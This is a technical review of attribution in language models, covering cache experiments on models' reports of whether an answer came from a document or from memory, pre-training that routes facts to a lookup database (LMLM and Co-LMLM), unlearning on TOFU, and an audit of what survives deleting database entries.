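A reliable way to turn off a model's memory would be valuable for attribution because it would supply the row missing from the four-run table, the one where the weights lack the facts. ParamMute comes closer to turning off memory than ordinary fine-tuning, but the perplexity figures show that it removes more than facts. Training a model from the start not to store facts would supply that row more directly.

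An answer that relies on a document is also only as accurate as the document. ParamMute raised agreement with the document from 26 to 81 on simple questions in ConFiQA, a benchmark that uses deliberately false documents and counts agreement with them as success. The same model would repeat the errors in a badly edited database.

### What a model's source report depends on

A user can also ask the model where its answer came from. Afendulev and colleagues used 155 facts, such as capitals, chemical symbols and book authors, to study what determines the model's reply to that question. They tested two OLMo models, with 7 and 32 billion weights, and two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 32 billion. After answering, each model had to attribute its answer to "context", meaning the document, or "knowledge", meaning its own memory.

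Their experiments use the key-value cache. As a transformer processes text, it saves two lists of numbers for each token at each layer. The first list, the key, helps determine how strongly later tokens attend to that token, and the second, the value, is the information they copy from it. When the source question arrives, the model reads the earlier conversation from the cache instead of processing it again. The cached numbers for the words "What is the capital of France?" depend on which document came before them.

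This suggests three ways the model could produce its report. It could check the document again for "Paris". It could check whether "Paris" agrees with its parametric knowledge. Or it could use information stored in the cache while it was answering. Afendulev and colleagues tested these by editing the cache after the model had answered but before they asked about the source. They kept only runs in which the original answer and report were as expected. The results were the same for all four models.

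| Edit to the cache after the answer | Reports that changed |
|---|---|
| Remove a false document | 0% |
| Replace a false document with an irrelevant one | 0% |
| Replace an irrelevant document with one stating the answer | 0% |
| Copy in the question and answer from a run with a different type of document | 100% |
| Copy in the question and answer from a run with the same type of document | 0% |

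In the first three rows, only the document's part of the cache changed. Suppose the model reads "The capital of France is Tokyo" and answers "Tokyo", and the document is then swapped for one about Canada. In such cases the model still reported "context", even though its input no longer mentioned Tokyo as the capital. It could quote the new document when asked, which shows that the swap had worked. The model therefore doesn't produce its report simply by rereading the document.

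In the fourth row, both runs contained the same question and answer, "Paris", but one run included a supporting document and the other an irrelevant or neutral one. Copying the numbers for the question and answer from one run into the other reversed the report every time. The answer's wording didn't change, so the report can't come only from judging whether "Paris" agrees with the model's knowledge. On longer Wikipedia passages, copying the numbers for the question and answer changed 97.2% to 100% of reports, while the edits to the document changed almost none.

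Copying only the question's part of the cache was less reliable. It often changed most of the reports, but in one test on the larger OLMo model it changed only 7%. Copying only the answer's part usually had little effect. The information seems to be spread over both parts, in a way that differs between models.

### Steering the report and the answer

On the two smaller models, Afendulev and colleagues then looked for a direction in the cache that controls the report. They took the average difference between the values in runs with a supporting document and in runs with an irrelevant one:

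d = average(V_supporting − V_irrelevant)

Adding a multiple of d to the question and answer pushes the report towards "context", and subtracting it pushes the report towards "knowledge". d was calculated from some types of fact and tested on others, so a direction based partly on facts about capitals also had to work for facts about painters. A shift of three times the average difference reversed 98.9% to 100% of reports across the four types of document, while shifts of the same size in random directions reversed at most 1.1%.

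At the natural size of the difference, the same direction reversed only between 0% and 43% of reports. This result alone doesn't show whether the model normally uses such a direction or whether a strong push along it merely overrides something else. A further experiment kept to natural sizes and copied only the components along the fitted directions, for both keys and values, from one run to another. This changed 97.9% of reports on OLMo and all of them on Qwen. Copying the whole question and answer but restoring these components to their original values changed only 1.1% of reports on OLMo and none on Qwen. Restoring a different set of components, chosen to account for a similar amount of the difference between runs, left at least 94.7% of the changes in place. A small part of the cache therefore accounts for nearly all of the effect.

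Applying the value directions while the model is answering can also change the answer. In one test, the model was instructed to follow a document that named Tokyo as the capital of France. Steering towards memory changed 71% of answers on OLMo and 51% on Qwen from the document's value to the remembered one. When the model was instructed to use memory and steered towards the document, 85% of answers on OLMo and 73% on Qwen changed the other way. Random directions changed at most 4.1% of answers in three of the four tests and 24% in the other. The state behind the report is therefore connected with the choice of source, so the model does not just make up the report afterwards.

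### Why the reports may still be wrong

These experiments show what the model's report of its source depends on, but they don't show that the report is accurate. Suppose the cache only records that a relevant document was available when the model answered. The model would then report "context" whenever a document contained the answer, even if it had ignored the document and recalled "Paris" from its weights. Every result in the table would be the same, because copying the cache would transfer that record and swapping the document afterwards would leave it unchanged.

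The selection of runs can't settle this either. When the document correctly named Paris, Afendulev and colleagues expected the report "context" and kept the runs that gave it, without measuring where "Paris" came from. The source is easier to infer when the document is false, since a model that answers "Tokyo" must have got it from the text. The reports usually matched the inferred source, but reports based only on which document was available would often match it too.

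To separate whether a document was available from whether the model used it, Afendulev and colleagues kept the false document in place and changed the instructions, so that the model answered "Tokyo" in one run and "Paris" in the other. The document was available in both runs, but the model used it in only one. A direction calculated from the difference between the runs also changed the model's reports of its source. When the document was true, applying the direction to the answer's part of the cache changed 77% of Qwen's "context" reports to "knowledge", but only 31% of OLMo's. However, the runs also differed in their instructions and answers, so the direction may encode one of those differences instead of use.

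An auditor therefore can't treat a source report as a record of which source the model used. The auditor could measure how accurate these reports are on the AttriWiki examples, where only one source can supply the name. High accuracy there would make the reports more credible, but it wouldn't show that they are accurate in the case of "Paris", where the document and the weights both contain the answer.

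## Models pre-trained to look facts up instead of storing them

A retrieved document often repeats a fact already stored in the model's weights, and ParamMute could not remove the copy in the weights without damaging other abilities. Another approach is to change pre-training so that the model stores as few facts as possible in its weights and is trained to look them up. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2026) trained small models this way in *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, and call them Limited Memory Language Models (LMLMs).

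### One sentence in training

Their example is the sentence "Napoleon was born on August 15, 1769." Before training, an annotator model inserts a database lookup just ahead of the date:

```
Napoleon was born on [Napoleon, Birth Date → August 15, 1769] August 15, 1769.
```

The brackets hold a triplet of an entity, a relation and a value. A copy of the triplet goes into the database, and the model trains on the whole line.

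Pre-training normally adjusts the weights to make every token in the text more probable. Zhao and colleagues multiply each token's part of the loss by a number m, which is 0 or 1:

loss = −Σ mₜ log p(token t | all earlier tokens)

Loss masking sets m to 0 for the value inside the brackets and the marker that closes them, and to 1 for every other token. The model still receives the masked date as input, but training doesn't penalize it for failing to predict the date.

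Without the mask, the model would have to predict "August 15, 1769" after "Napoleon, Birth Date". Nothing earlier in the sentence contains the date, so the model could only improve by storing it in its weights. With the mask, the model learns to write the query instead. For that, it has to learn that people have birth dates, but it doesn't need to store Napoleon's.

The second copy of the date, outside the brackets, does count towards the loss, but the model can copy the date from a few words earlier, which is much easier than memorising it. Once the model has learned to copy, its loss on these tokens is small, so they do little to train it to store the date as well.

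The mask covers only facts that the annotator has marked. If the annotator misses a sentence in another article saying that Napoleon turned 30 in August 1799, the model trains on it as ordinary text and may learn his year of birth.

GPT-4o annotated the first passages, and a Llama model with 8 billion weights, trained on those annotations, then annotated a Wikipedia collection of about 3 billion tokens. GPT-4o could see each whole passage, so it sometimes wrote queries that depended on later words. A model that writes from left to right can't produce such queries, so Zhao and colleagues used another model to filter out the lookups that were hardest to predict. The database holds 54.6 million triplets about 9.5 million entities.

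### The same sentence at inference

When the trained model has to give Napoleon's date of birth, it writes "Napoleon was born on" and then a query. The system compares the query with the stored triplets by meaning, so "Napoleon, Birthday" matches "Napoleon, Birth Date". The system inserts the stored value, and the model continues from there. If no triplet is similar enough, the system normally inserts "unknown", a case that training didn't cover.

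Every lookup leaves a readable record of the query and the returned value, which is useful for debugging and auditing, but the model can still write something other than that value. *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, includes an example in a generated biography of the footballer Ko Itakura. The model looked up the manager under whom he became a regular player, and the database returned "Japan national team", but the model wrote "Shinji Ono". An auditor therefore has to compare each returned value with the text that follows it and can't assume that the lookup was the source.

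### Co-LMLM

Many facts don't fit into a triplet, and writing out a query takes time. *Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that stores short pieces of ordinary text instead of triplets and needs no written query.

When the model needs a fact, it writes a special fact token. The system uses the model's last-layer hidden state at that token as a query to find the most similar stored state. It then inserts the text saved with that state and adds a closing marker. In one example, someone asks who wrote the book *Smoke*. The model writes the fact token, the system inserts "Lisa Unger", and the model then names her in its answer.

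Co-LMLM searches by hidden state, as kNN-LM does, but it reads the retrieved text instead of mixing probabilities, so the store's exact share of a prediction can't be calculated. An auditor can read the retrieved text and trace it to its source document, but can't read the query, which is a hidden state. An LMLM's queries are readable, so one such as "Napoleon, Birthplace" would immediately show if the model had looked up the wrong thing.

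Training has to teach the model both to write and to search, so the loss has two parts:

loss = L_next-token + 0.25 × L_contrastive

The next-token part of the loss works as in an LMLM: the inserted fact and the closing marker are masked. The opening fact token still counts toward the loss, because the model has to learn when to look something up.

For the contrastive part, the annotators write a question for every marked fact. "Oslo" in "Norvik is based in Oslo" might come with "Where is Norvik based?" The same model reads the question, which ends in another special token. Let f be the hidden state at the fact token and q the state at the end of the matching question, both scaled to length 1. Training makes f similar to its own question and different from the other questions in the batch by minimising

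−log [ exp(f·q/τ) / Σₖ exp(f·qₖ/τ) ]

The sum covers all the questions in the batch, and τ is 0.07. If there are only two questions, and f·q is 0.5 for the right one and 0.4 for the other, the fraction in the brackets is 0.81. It approaches 1 as the gap between the two values widens. A second term does the reverse, comparing each question with all the facts.

The questions are needed only for training. To build the index, Feldman and colleagues run the trained model over the annotated text and save its hidden state at every fact token, along with the marked words. Wikipedia yields about 240 million entries, compared with about 145 million in an LMLM database they rebuilt from the same text.

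### Facts that stay in the weights by design

Very familiar facts are not meant to go into this index. The instructions for annotating the first documents exclude whatever an educated adult would know without looking it up, giving "Paris is the capital of France" as an example. Co-LMLM therefore learns that fact in its weights, as an ordinary language model does. If it also receives a document about France, the weights and the document are again redundant sources.

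Leaving familiar facts in the weights may reduce accuracy only slightly. Zhao and colleagues trained models with different proportions of the facts moved to the database, starting with those hardest for a standard model to learn. FactScore, the percentage of claims in generated biographies that a trusted source supports, rose from 10.1 with no facts moved to 26.1 with half of them moved, but only to 30.6 with all of them moved. The easier half still matters for attribution, because those facts are the most likely to be available from both the weights and the database.

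### Comparison with standard models

Feldman and colleagues trained Co-LMLM models with 135 million and 360 million weights on Wikipedia, each alongside a standard model of the same size without lookups. They measured perplexity on 1,000 articles from Simple English Wikipedia, which covers many of the same facts in different words. Co-LMLM lowered perplexity from 14.4 to 11.8 at the smaller size and from 14.0 to 10.5 at the larger.

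These figures are somewhat optimistic, because the test places the fact tokens where the annotators put them, so the model doesn't have to predict when a lookup is needed. Co-LMLM still did better than the standard models on a stricter version that also penalises the model for giving the fact token a low probability.

The next table gives the percentage of correct answers on two sets of questions. PopQA asks about little-known people, places and works. SimpleQA Verified, a version of SimpleQA, has 1,000 deliberately difficult questions.

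| | PopQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, 135M | 15.2 | 0.1 |
| Rebuilt LMLM, 135M | 27.2 | 6.2 |
| Co-LMLM, 135M | 47.3 | 18.2 |
| Standard, 360M | 16.2 | 0.3 |
| Rebuilt LMLM, 360M | 26.6 | 5.6 |
| Co-LMLM, 360M | 46.5 | 21.2 |

The larger Co-LMLM does no better than the smaller one on PopQA, as one would expect if most of the answers come from the index.

The rebuilt LMLM's PopQA scores are much lower than those in the original work, where a model with 382 million weights scored 50.8. Zhao and colleagues had turned each question into a sentence to complete, for instance by adding "Ufa is the capital of" after "What is Ufa the capital of?" This wording puts the entity and relation directly before the lookup and probably accounts for much of the difference.

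A 360M Co-LMLM trained on web text and Wikipedia scored 21.7 on SimpleQA. Feldman and colleagues point out that this is higher than the public leaderboard score of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a far larger model. But SimpleQA is meant to measure what models can recall from their weights, and Co-LMLM could look up answers in an index of 240 million facts.

A fairer comparison gives the standard model retrieved documents. With four Wikipedia passages in its input, the standard model trained on the same web text scored 15.3 on SimpleQA. On PopQA it scored 33.9, compared with 50.6 for this Co-LMLM. The standard model with passages did better on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions (42.5 to 36.9), and far better on T-REx (86.4 to 54.5). T-REx asks the model to complete factual statements taken from Wikipedia, so a search can often find the exact sentence.

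Moving facts out of the weights did little harm to general language ability. On five tests of common sense and simple science, the 360M Co-LMLM model averaged 40.6 after training on Wikipedia, compared with 41.8 for the standard model of the same size. After training on web text, the averages were 55.1 for Co-LMLM and 55.0 for the standard model.

### Switching retrieval off

If masking works, a Co-LMLM should do badly without its index. Feldman and colleagues tested this by making the fact token practically impossible to write, so the model had to answer from its weights. These are the results for the 360M models trained on Wikipedia:

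| | Standard | Co-LMLM | Co-LMLM, retrieval off |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 7.5 | 31.4 | 6.0 |
| PopQA | 16.2 | 46.5 | 13.5 |
| SimpleQA | 0.3 | 21.2 | 0.7 |
| T-REx | 46.3 | 47.4 | 27.4 |
| FactScore | 10.0 | 34.2 | 18.7 |

Feldman and colleagues conclude from the drops in score between the last two columns that Co-LMLM "genuinely shifts factual knowledge" from the weights to the index. The drops do show that most of its correct answers on PopQA and SimpleQA depended on retrieval, but testing whether masking kept facts out of the weights requires comparing the last column with the first. The standard model was trained on the same text without the mask, so its score shows how much a model of this size would otherwise have learned.

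On PopQA, that comparison gives only weak evidence for masking: the standard model scores 16.2 and the masked one 13.5. A model this small stores few rare facts even when trained to, so masking had little to prevent. At 135 million weights, masking does not lower the score, with the standard model at 15.2 and the masked one at 15.4.

T-REx gives much better evidence. Without retrieval, Co-LMLM scores 27.4 and the standard model 46.3, so Co-LMLM has either stored fewer of these facts or become worse at stating them. But it still completes 59% as many statements as the standard model. Some of its correct completions will be good guesses. For example, one statement describes Jaideep Sahni, born in 1968, as an Indian "actor", which a model could guess from the kind of sentence without knowing anything about him. Others may be facts that the annotators left out or that the text repeats in an unmarked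 form.

The result is reversed on FactScore, where Co-LMLM's biographies without retrieval are more accurate than the standard model's, by 18.7 to 10.0. The same holds for the 135M models (18.0 to 10.4) and the models trained on web text (16.2 to 11.9), so chance is an unlikely explanation. Co-LMLM's weights may contain more true facts about these people than the standard model's do. It's also possible that Co-LMLM makes safer claims. The score is the percentage of a biography's claims that are true, so a vague biography can score higher than a detailed one, and a biography that misidentifies its subject gets almost everything wrong. In the LMLM work, one standard model described Ko Itakura as an ancient settlement and another described him as a music album. Counting the true claims in each biography and checking how specific they are would help to distinguish these explanations.

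The original LMLMs had mixed results on the same test. With the database off, Zhao and colleagues found that the LMLMs scored lower than the standard model on T-REx at all four sizes (38.5 against 52.0 for the largest). On FactScore, the LMLMs scored lower at two sizes and higher at the other two. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some factual knowledge remains in the weights.

Blocking the fact token may also hide knowledge that the weights contain, so a low score with retrieval off does not prove that the facts are absent. During training, the model wrote most names and dates just after a lookup. Writing them without one is unfamiliar, and the model may fail to state a fact that another prompt or a little fine-tuning would bring out. An average over thousands of questions also does not identify which facts remain. Identifying them would require deleting facts individually and testing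 for each one.

Even so, this test approximates the missing row of the four-run table, where the weights lack the facts, better than the earlier substitutes did. The masked model fills both cells of that row, one when run with its index and the other without it. A standard model run without documents fills the bottom left cell. The remaining cell needs a model that has stored the facts and can also use the same index, but the standard models were never trained to use that index.

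### Deleting entries in the TOFU test

If a fact is only in the database, removing its entry should be enough to make the model forget it. TOFU, a benchmark for unlearning, tests this with 200 invented authors and 20 questions and answers about each. A model first trains on all 4,000 pairs and then has to forget 5% of them, the forget set. For comparison, a "retain model" trains only on the other 95%. This is the hypothetical second model from the definition of unlearning, and here training it takes little enough compute to be practical.

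TOFU measures forgetting with a statistical test of whether the unlearned model's outputs on the forget set differ from the retain model's. A p-value below 0.05 means the two models are distinguishable and the unlearning has failed. A separate utility score, from 0 to 1, averages the unlearned model's performance on the remaining invented authors, real authors and general facts.

Zhao and colleagues simply deleted the forget set's entries from the database. The other methods in this table retrain the weights of an ordinary Llama model with 1 billion weights:

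| | Utility | Forgetting (p-value) |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.60 | below 0.001 |
| Retain model | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | below 0.001 |
| SimNPO | 0.58 | below 0.001 |
| NPO | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| LMLM from the same Llama, entries deleted | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| LMLM with 382M weights, entries deleted | 0.43 | 0.70 |

Gradient ascent, which trains the model to make the unwanted answers less probable, destroyed the model's other abilities. NPO (negative preference optimisation) does this in a more controlled way. It was the only retraining method in the comparison to pass the test, but it cut utility from 0.60 to 0.45. SimNPO, a variant, kept utility high but didn't make the model forget. Deleting entries passed the test without reducing utility. The 382M model scored low because it is a weaker model, not because the deletion damaged it. Feldman and colleagues report that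 a 360M Co-LMLM also passed without losing utility.

A p-value above 0.05 only means that the test found no clear difference, so a p-value of 0.70 doesn't indicate better forgetting than one of 0.31. The utility scores are also not strictly comparable, because they depend partly on the probability of the correct answer, and an LMLM's text contains lookups that an ordinary model's text lacks.

TOFU is also an easy case for this design. The authors in its questions are invented, so no model could have learned about them earlier. GPT-4o annotated every question and answer, and Zhao and colleagues assumed that the database held all of the invented knowledge. Facts about a real person appear in many documents with different wordings, and annotation will miss some of them. The 1-billion-weight LMLM also began as an ordinary pre-trained Llama and learned to use lookups only in fine-tuning, so its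 result is better evidence for masking in general than for masking during pre-training.

In a related experiment, Zhao and colleagues tracked the loss on the returned values while a model trained on TOFU. The loss fell quickly with ordinary fine-tuning, which means the model was memorising the answers, but stayed high with masking. The high loss confirms that the model trained with masking didn't learn to predict a value inside the brackets, but the experiment doesn't test whether that model could state the same fact in an ordinary sentence.

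Changing an entry can also update answers that depend on it. To answer where Anna's employer is based, a model might look up her employer, Norvik, and then Norvik's location. If Norvik moves to Bergen, changing its location entry corrects both this answer and the answer to where Norvik is based. On a benchmark of such questions with altered facts, a 382M LMLM answered 69.6% correctly after changes to the database alone, compared with 61.8% for the better of two other editing methods. Zhao and colleagues treat the result as an upper bound because the model had been trained on more than 5,000 similar questions and the benchmark supplied a complete and correct database.

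### Costs and limits

Annotating the text takes more computation than training a standard model. For the 382M LMLM, Zhao and colleagues estimate that annotation takes 5.5 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. Training takes another 6.3 × 10¹⁹, compared with 3.7 × 10¹⁹ for a standard model of the same size, because the lookups make the text longer. Together, annotation and training take about 3.2 times as much computation as training the standard model, though the annotated text can be reused for other models. The LMLM also answers more slowly, at 21 milliseconds per token instead of 9.5. Co-LMLM avoids much of this delay by forming a query in about 2 milliseconds, compared with 29 for a version that writes out a question, not counting the search itself.

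The annotation is also imperfect. In a check of 25 Wikipedia articles, done mostly by another language model, 76% of Co-LMLM's annotations were entirely correct. The annotators missed 19 of 723 facts. The model trains on a missed fact as ordinary text, so there is no entry to remove if someone later wants to delete it.

An index of 240 million entries is large for a model with 360 million weights, and adding web text increases it to 2.2 billion entries. Feldman and colleagues compressed each key in the larger index to 96 bytes, so the keys alone take up about 210 gigabytes. The larger index greatly improved perplexity on web text, which contains many facts missing from an index built only from Wikipedia.

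The model can also err in deciding when to look something up. Feldman and colleagues examined 100 PopQA answers from the Co-LMLM trained on web text, of which 45 were wrong. In 32 of these the lookup returned the wrong text, and in 12 the model never looked up the fact it needed. For example, when asked who wrote the screenplay of *Mary's Ankle*, it looked up the film's year, genre and director but not the screenwriter. In the remaining case it retrieved the right text but failed to use it. Nearly every fault is therefore visible in the log, which makes debugging easier than with ordinary retrieval.

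Forcing a lookup before every answer raised scores on most tests, by up to 9.3 points. On PopQA, however, it corrected 101 wrong answers but made 63 right ones wrong. When the model doesn't look anything up, or the index has no close match, it answers from its weights, and an auditor has no entry to check.

These models are all small, and the factual tests mostly cover the kind of facts found in Wikipedia. A larger model memorises more from the same text, so masking would have to prevent more memorisation, and the model would be more likely to learn a fact from mentions that were left unmarked. Nobody has yet shown how much factual knowledge a large model trained with masking would retain.

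The index also depends on the exact model that built it. Its keys are that model's hidden states, and fine-tuning changes those states, so a query from the fine-tuned model may no longer match the right entry. Running the new model over the whole annotated collection would produce new keys, but that would mean processing billions of tokens after each round of fine-tuning. Feldman and colleagues leave open how to adapt an existing index instead. An LMLM's database doesn't have this problem, because its queries and entries are text.

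## Deleting a fact from the database and testing what survives

A model that looks facts up in a database should forget a fact once someone deletes its entry. It can still give the deleted answer if its weights also contain the fact, or if another entry leads to the same answer. The TOFU test gave one overall score for forgetting, which can't distinguish these causes. An audit published in July 2026 tested for each cause separately, using the 382-million-weight LMLM that Zhao and colleagues released.

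### Three runs for each fact

The auditors asked the model about each fact under three conditions: with the database intact, with the fact deleted and retrieval on, and with the fact deleted and retrieval off. The weights stayed the same, so any difference between the answers came from the database or from retrieval.

This is a version of the four-run design, in which the entry is either present or deleted and retrieval is either on or off. Three runs are enough because deleting an entry can't affect a model that has no access to the database, so a single run with retrieval off shows what the model states from its weights.

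Let Y_on be 1 if the model answers correctly after the deletion with retrieval on, and 0 if it doesn't. Let Y_off be the same for retrieval off. Let G be 1 if any entry that the system retrieved still states the deleted fact, and 0 otherwise. The auditors' three measures for each fact are then:

L = Y_off

R = Y_on × (1 − Y_off)

A = Y_on × (1 − G)

L marks parametric leakage, a correct answer with retrieval off. R marks retrieval-mediated correctness, a correct answer given only with retrieval on. A marks a retrieval artifact, a correct answer given when the system retrieved no entry stating the deleted fact. Averaging each measure over all the tests gives a rate.

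### Deleting the capital of the United States

Suppose someone asks for the capital of the United States. With the database intact, the model looks up "United States, Capital" and answers "Washington, D.C."

To delete this fact, the auditors removed its triplet and every alias of that triplet. An entry counts as an alias only if its entity, relation and value each match the target's or are another name for it. For example, "USA, Capital → Washington, D.C." would also be deleted.

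One of the auditors' databases also contains the triplet "Government of United States, Seat of Government → Washington, D.C." Its entity and relation differ from the target's, so it stays in the database after the deletion. When the model queries the database for the capital, the system finds this entry instead and returns the same city. The answer is still correct, and no retrieved entry contains the deleted fact in its original form, so A is 1. If the model also fails to give the answer with retrieval off, R is 1 and L is 0.

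In another database, the closest surviving entry is "United States, Largest City → New York City". The model now answers that the capital is New York City. Y_on is 0, so R and A are both 0, as they would be if the model had answered "unknown". By these measures the deletion succeeded, but it also replaced a true answer with a false one. Anyone who also wants the system to be reliable would have to count such false answers separately.

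### Thirteen databases and six phrasings

The auditors built twelve small databases, four for each of three subjects (countries, politicians and sports), with 100 to 240 facts in each. The four versions differ in what remains after a deletion:

- Base contains plain facts with little overlap.
- Alias contains the same fact under several names, such as "the current POTUS" and "the president of the USA".
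- Noise contains many different facts with the same answer, like the entry about the seat of government.
- Collision contains similar facts with different answers, like the entry about the largest city.

The thirteenth was the database released with the LMLM. The auditors tested 100 of its facts and asked about each one in six ways. For the fact that Geri Halliwell is famous for the Spice Girls, they used a direct question, a reworded question and an unfinished sentence ("Geri Halliwell is famous for"). Of the other three prompts, one added some context, one put a request to describe her before the unfinished sentence, and one gave two solved examples first.

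This makes 2,038 facts and 12,228 tests. The counts below follow from the audit's published rates. The last column gives the share of tests in which the model produced the deleted answer with retrieval on, off or both.

| Database | Tests | Correct only with retrieval on | Correct with retrieval off | Deleted answer survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 600 | 4 | 0 | 0.7% |
| Base | 1,920 | 69 | 2 | 3.7% |
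| Alias | 3,840 | 236 | 4 | 6.2% |
| Collision | 2,748 | 195 | 3 | 7.2% |
| Noise | 3,120 | 418 | 5 | 13.6% |

Parametric leakage occurred in 14 of the 12,228 tests, or 0.11%. Almost all the answers that survived deletion needed retrieval, and they were most common where other database entries contained the same answer. The auditors conclude that the completeness of a deletion depends mainly on the database and whoever maintains it, and hardly at all on the model.

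### Why two of the rates had to match

The auditors infer that similar entries produced most of the surviving answers, partly because R and the artifact rate are nearly identical in every database.

However, the match follows from the definitions. If a deletion removes every entry that states the fact, G is always 0 and A equals Y_on. If the model also never answers correctly with retrieval off, R equals Y_on too, so the two rates must be the same, whatever produced the answers.

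Comparing them is still a useful check on the deletion. If the auditors had missed a copy of a fact and the system had retrieved it, G would have been 1, and that answer would have counted towards R but not A. The artifact rate was never below R in any group of tests, so the published rates give no sign of missed copies. In two groups of sports questions it was slightly higher, because the model also answered three of those questions correctly with retrieval off. All the tests together give these totals:

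| | Correct with retrieval off | Wrong with retrieval off |
|---|---|---|
| Correct with retrieval on | 3 | 922 |
| Wrong with retrieval on | 11 | 11,292 |

The 922 tests show that retrieval was necessary for those answers, but not that the retrieved entries contained them. A related entry might instead have helped the model recall the fact from its weights, in which case the answer needed both sources. An engineer can settle this by checking in the retrieval log whether the value returned is the model's answer, as it is in the Noise example about Washington.

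In the 11 tests at the bottom left, the lookup interfered with an answer that the model could give without it. The auditors compared the counts of these two kinds of test using McNemar's test, which measures how surprising the imbalance would be if retrieval helped and hurt equally often. For all four versions of their own databases, the p-value was below 0.001. For the released database, retrieval helped four times and never hurt. Four coin tosses all land the same way one time in eight, so the p-value is 0.125, which is weak evidence.

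McNemar's test also assumes that the tests are independent, but each fact appears in six of them. The exact p-values are therefore probably too small, though this can hardly change the conclusion, given the counts of 418 tests against 3 in the Noise databases.

### Databases that failed before any deletion

The average for each version hides large differences between subjects. This table gives R, with an asterisk where the system answered almost nothing correctly even before the deletion:

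| | Countries | Politicians | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 4.8% | 4.9% | 0.8%* |
| Alias | 13.5% | 5.1% | 0%* |
| Collision | 12.6% | 6.1% | 3.2% |
| Noise | 34.9% | 0%* | 4.3% |

In the three databases with an asterisk, a low rate doesn't show that deletion worked, because the model gave hardly any correct answers before deletion. On direct questions about sports in the Base version, the model's answers overlapped more with the correct ones when retrieval was off (F1 of 5.8) than when it had the whole database (1.0). Leaving out the politicians would raise the overall Noise figure from 13.6% to about 21%.

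The result for countries is much worse than the average. On direct questions in the Noise version, the F1 score was 63.1 before the deletion and 46.7 after it, so about three quarters of the score survived. The high average for Noise comes mainly from countries. In sports, Noise was only slightly worse than Collision.

The wording of a question may also matter more than the auditors suggest. They infer that wording has little independent effect on what survives, because the average F1 scores for the six phrasings across all the databases ranged from about 17 to 57 before deletion but only from 7 to 10 afterwards. In the Noise database about countries, however, R was 45.6% for direct questions and 23.3% for questions preceded by solved examples. Someone who tested a deletion with only one phrasing could seriously misjudge how much survived.

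### Does low leakage mean that the weights are empty?

The leakage rate of 0.11% is not by itself strong evidence that training kept the facts out of the weights, because the auditors tested only this model, with no standard model of the same size for comparison. Small models recall few facts anyway, so a standard one might also have scored close to zero on these questions.

Some of the facts may also be too recent for the weights to contain. The auditors illustrate their politicians database with the question of who the 47th US president is. Donald Trump took that office in January 2025, but the model's training text came from a collection assembled in 2024. A model can't leak facts that were missing from its training text, and a standard model trained on the same text would help to identify questions about them.

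The original LMLM experiments come closest to this control. With the database off, the 382M model still completed about three quarters as many T-REx statements as a standard model of the same size. In biographies, Zhao and colleagues found that 12.8% of its claims were supported, compared with 14.0% for the standard model, so masking made little difference there. Co-LMLM also completed many T-REx statements without retrieval.

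These figures can be reconciled with 0.11%, because the tests differ in at least three ways.

One is the scoring. On T-REx, Feldman and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it appeared among the first five words. The auditors required the model's whole output to match the answer or an alias of it, so "Paris, which lies on the Seine" might not count as "Paris". In the Base database about countries, the prompts that asked for a description and then ended in an unfinished sentence produced no exact matches with retrieval off. On average, the outputs contained 18% of the words in the correct answers, but only about 4% of the words in the outputs belonged to those answers, which suggests the outputs were much longer than the answers. Some of this overlap may come from common words, but some outputs may state the deleted fact and then continue. Reading the 100 outputs would show how many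 do.

The tests also turn retrieval off differently. In the audit, a lookup with retrieval off returns "unknown", and the auditors had raised the probability of the tokens that start and form a lookup. If the system inserts "unknown" into the text, as the original LMLM normally does, the word appears where training taught the model to find the answer. The model may then copy "unknown" even if its weights contain the fact. Feldman and colleagues instead prevented Co-LMLM from starting a lookup, so it had to continue in ordinary text.

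Finally, T-REx statements resemble the models' training text more than the audit's direct questions do. A model can also guess some T-REx statements, but guessing affects the audit too. The auditors illustrate leakage with the fact that Michael Jordan's sport is basketball, which a model might guess if it knew only that he was an athlete.

The low rate therefore shows that the model rarely gives exactly the deleted answer after a failed lookup. To find out whether the weights contain the fact, the auditors could block lookups, accept answers within a longer sentence, and run a standard model on the same prompts. They could also sample several answers to each question, because the audit always took the most probable next token. An answer with a 5% probability would never appear that way, but it would turn up about once in 20 random samples.

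### What the system does when a lookup fails

The audit's results also depend on the similarity threshold for retrieval, which is separate from both the weights and the database. The system scores the similarity between a query and each entry from −1 to 1, and normally accepts only entries that score at least 0.6. In the audit, if no entry reached 0.6, the system searched again with the threshold at −1 and returned the nearest entry, however different it was. The model therefore always received a value while retrieval was on, even after an entry was deleted.

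The original LMLM behaves differently. When it writes a biography, Zhao and colleagues explain, a failed lookup inserts "unknown". On T-REx, the model continues without a lookup. Co-LMLM also returns to ordinary text if no entry scores at least 0.7. These choices affect where a deleted answer can come from when no similar entry remains:

| After a failed lookup | Used in | Likeliest source of a deleted answer |
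|---|---|---|
| Insert "unknown" | Original LMLM, biographies | The weights, though "unknown" may discourage the answer |
| Insert the nearest entry | The audit | Another entry |
| Continue without a value | Co-LMLM, and the original LMLM on T-REx | The weights |

Some of the surviving answers may therefore disappear if the system returns "unknown". The auditors could estimate how many by counting the answers that came from entries scoring below 0.6. This would also show whether an entry like the one about the seat of government is similar enough to be retrieved under the normal rule. The auditors propose testing other limits and search methods to help separate the database's effect from the retriever's.

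The size of the database probably matters too. The auditors tested databases of a few hundred facts. The full LMLM database is much larger, so it has many more entries that could repeat a deleted answer in different words, and more wrong entries that the system could choose instead. The auditors leave tests at this scale to future work, and their rates are not a basis for predicting the results.

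### What someone could certify after a deletion

Suppose Anna asks a company to delete the fact that she works for Norvik. The company removes "Anna, Employer → Norvik" and all its aliases, but the database also contains "Norvik, Employee → Anna". A question about Anna's employer may now fail, while a question about Norvik's employees still returns her name. The audit would miss this because it repeats only questions about the deleted entry.

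Tavakoli and Sanderson (2026) point out in *Deletion Isn't Enough* that a duty of non-disclosure often applies to a statement, while systems that answer from retrieved documents delete records or restrict access to them. Such a system can appear to comply and still reveal the statement in an answer.

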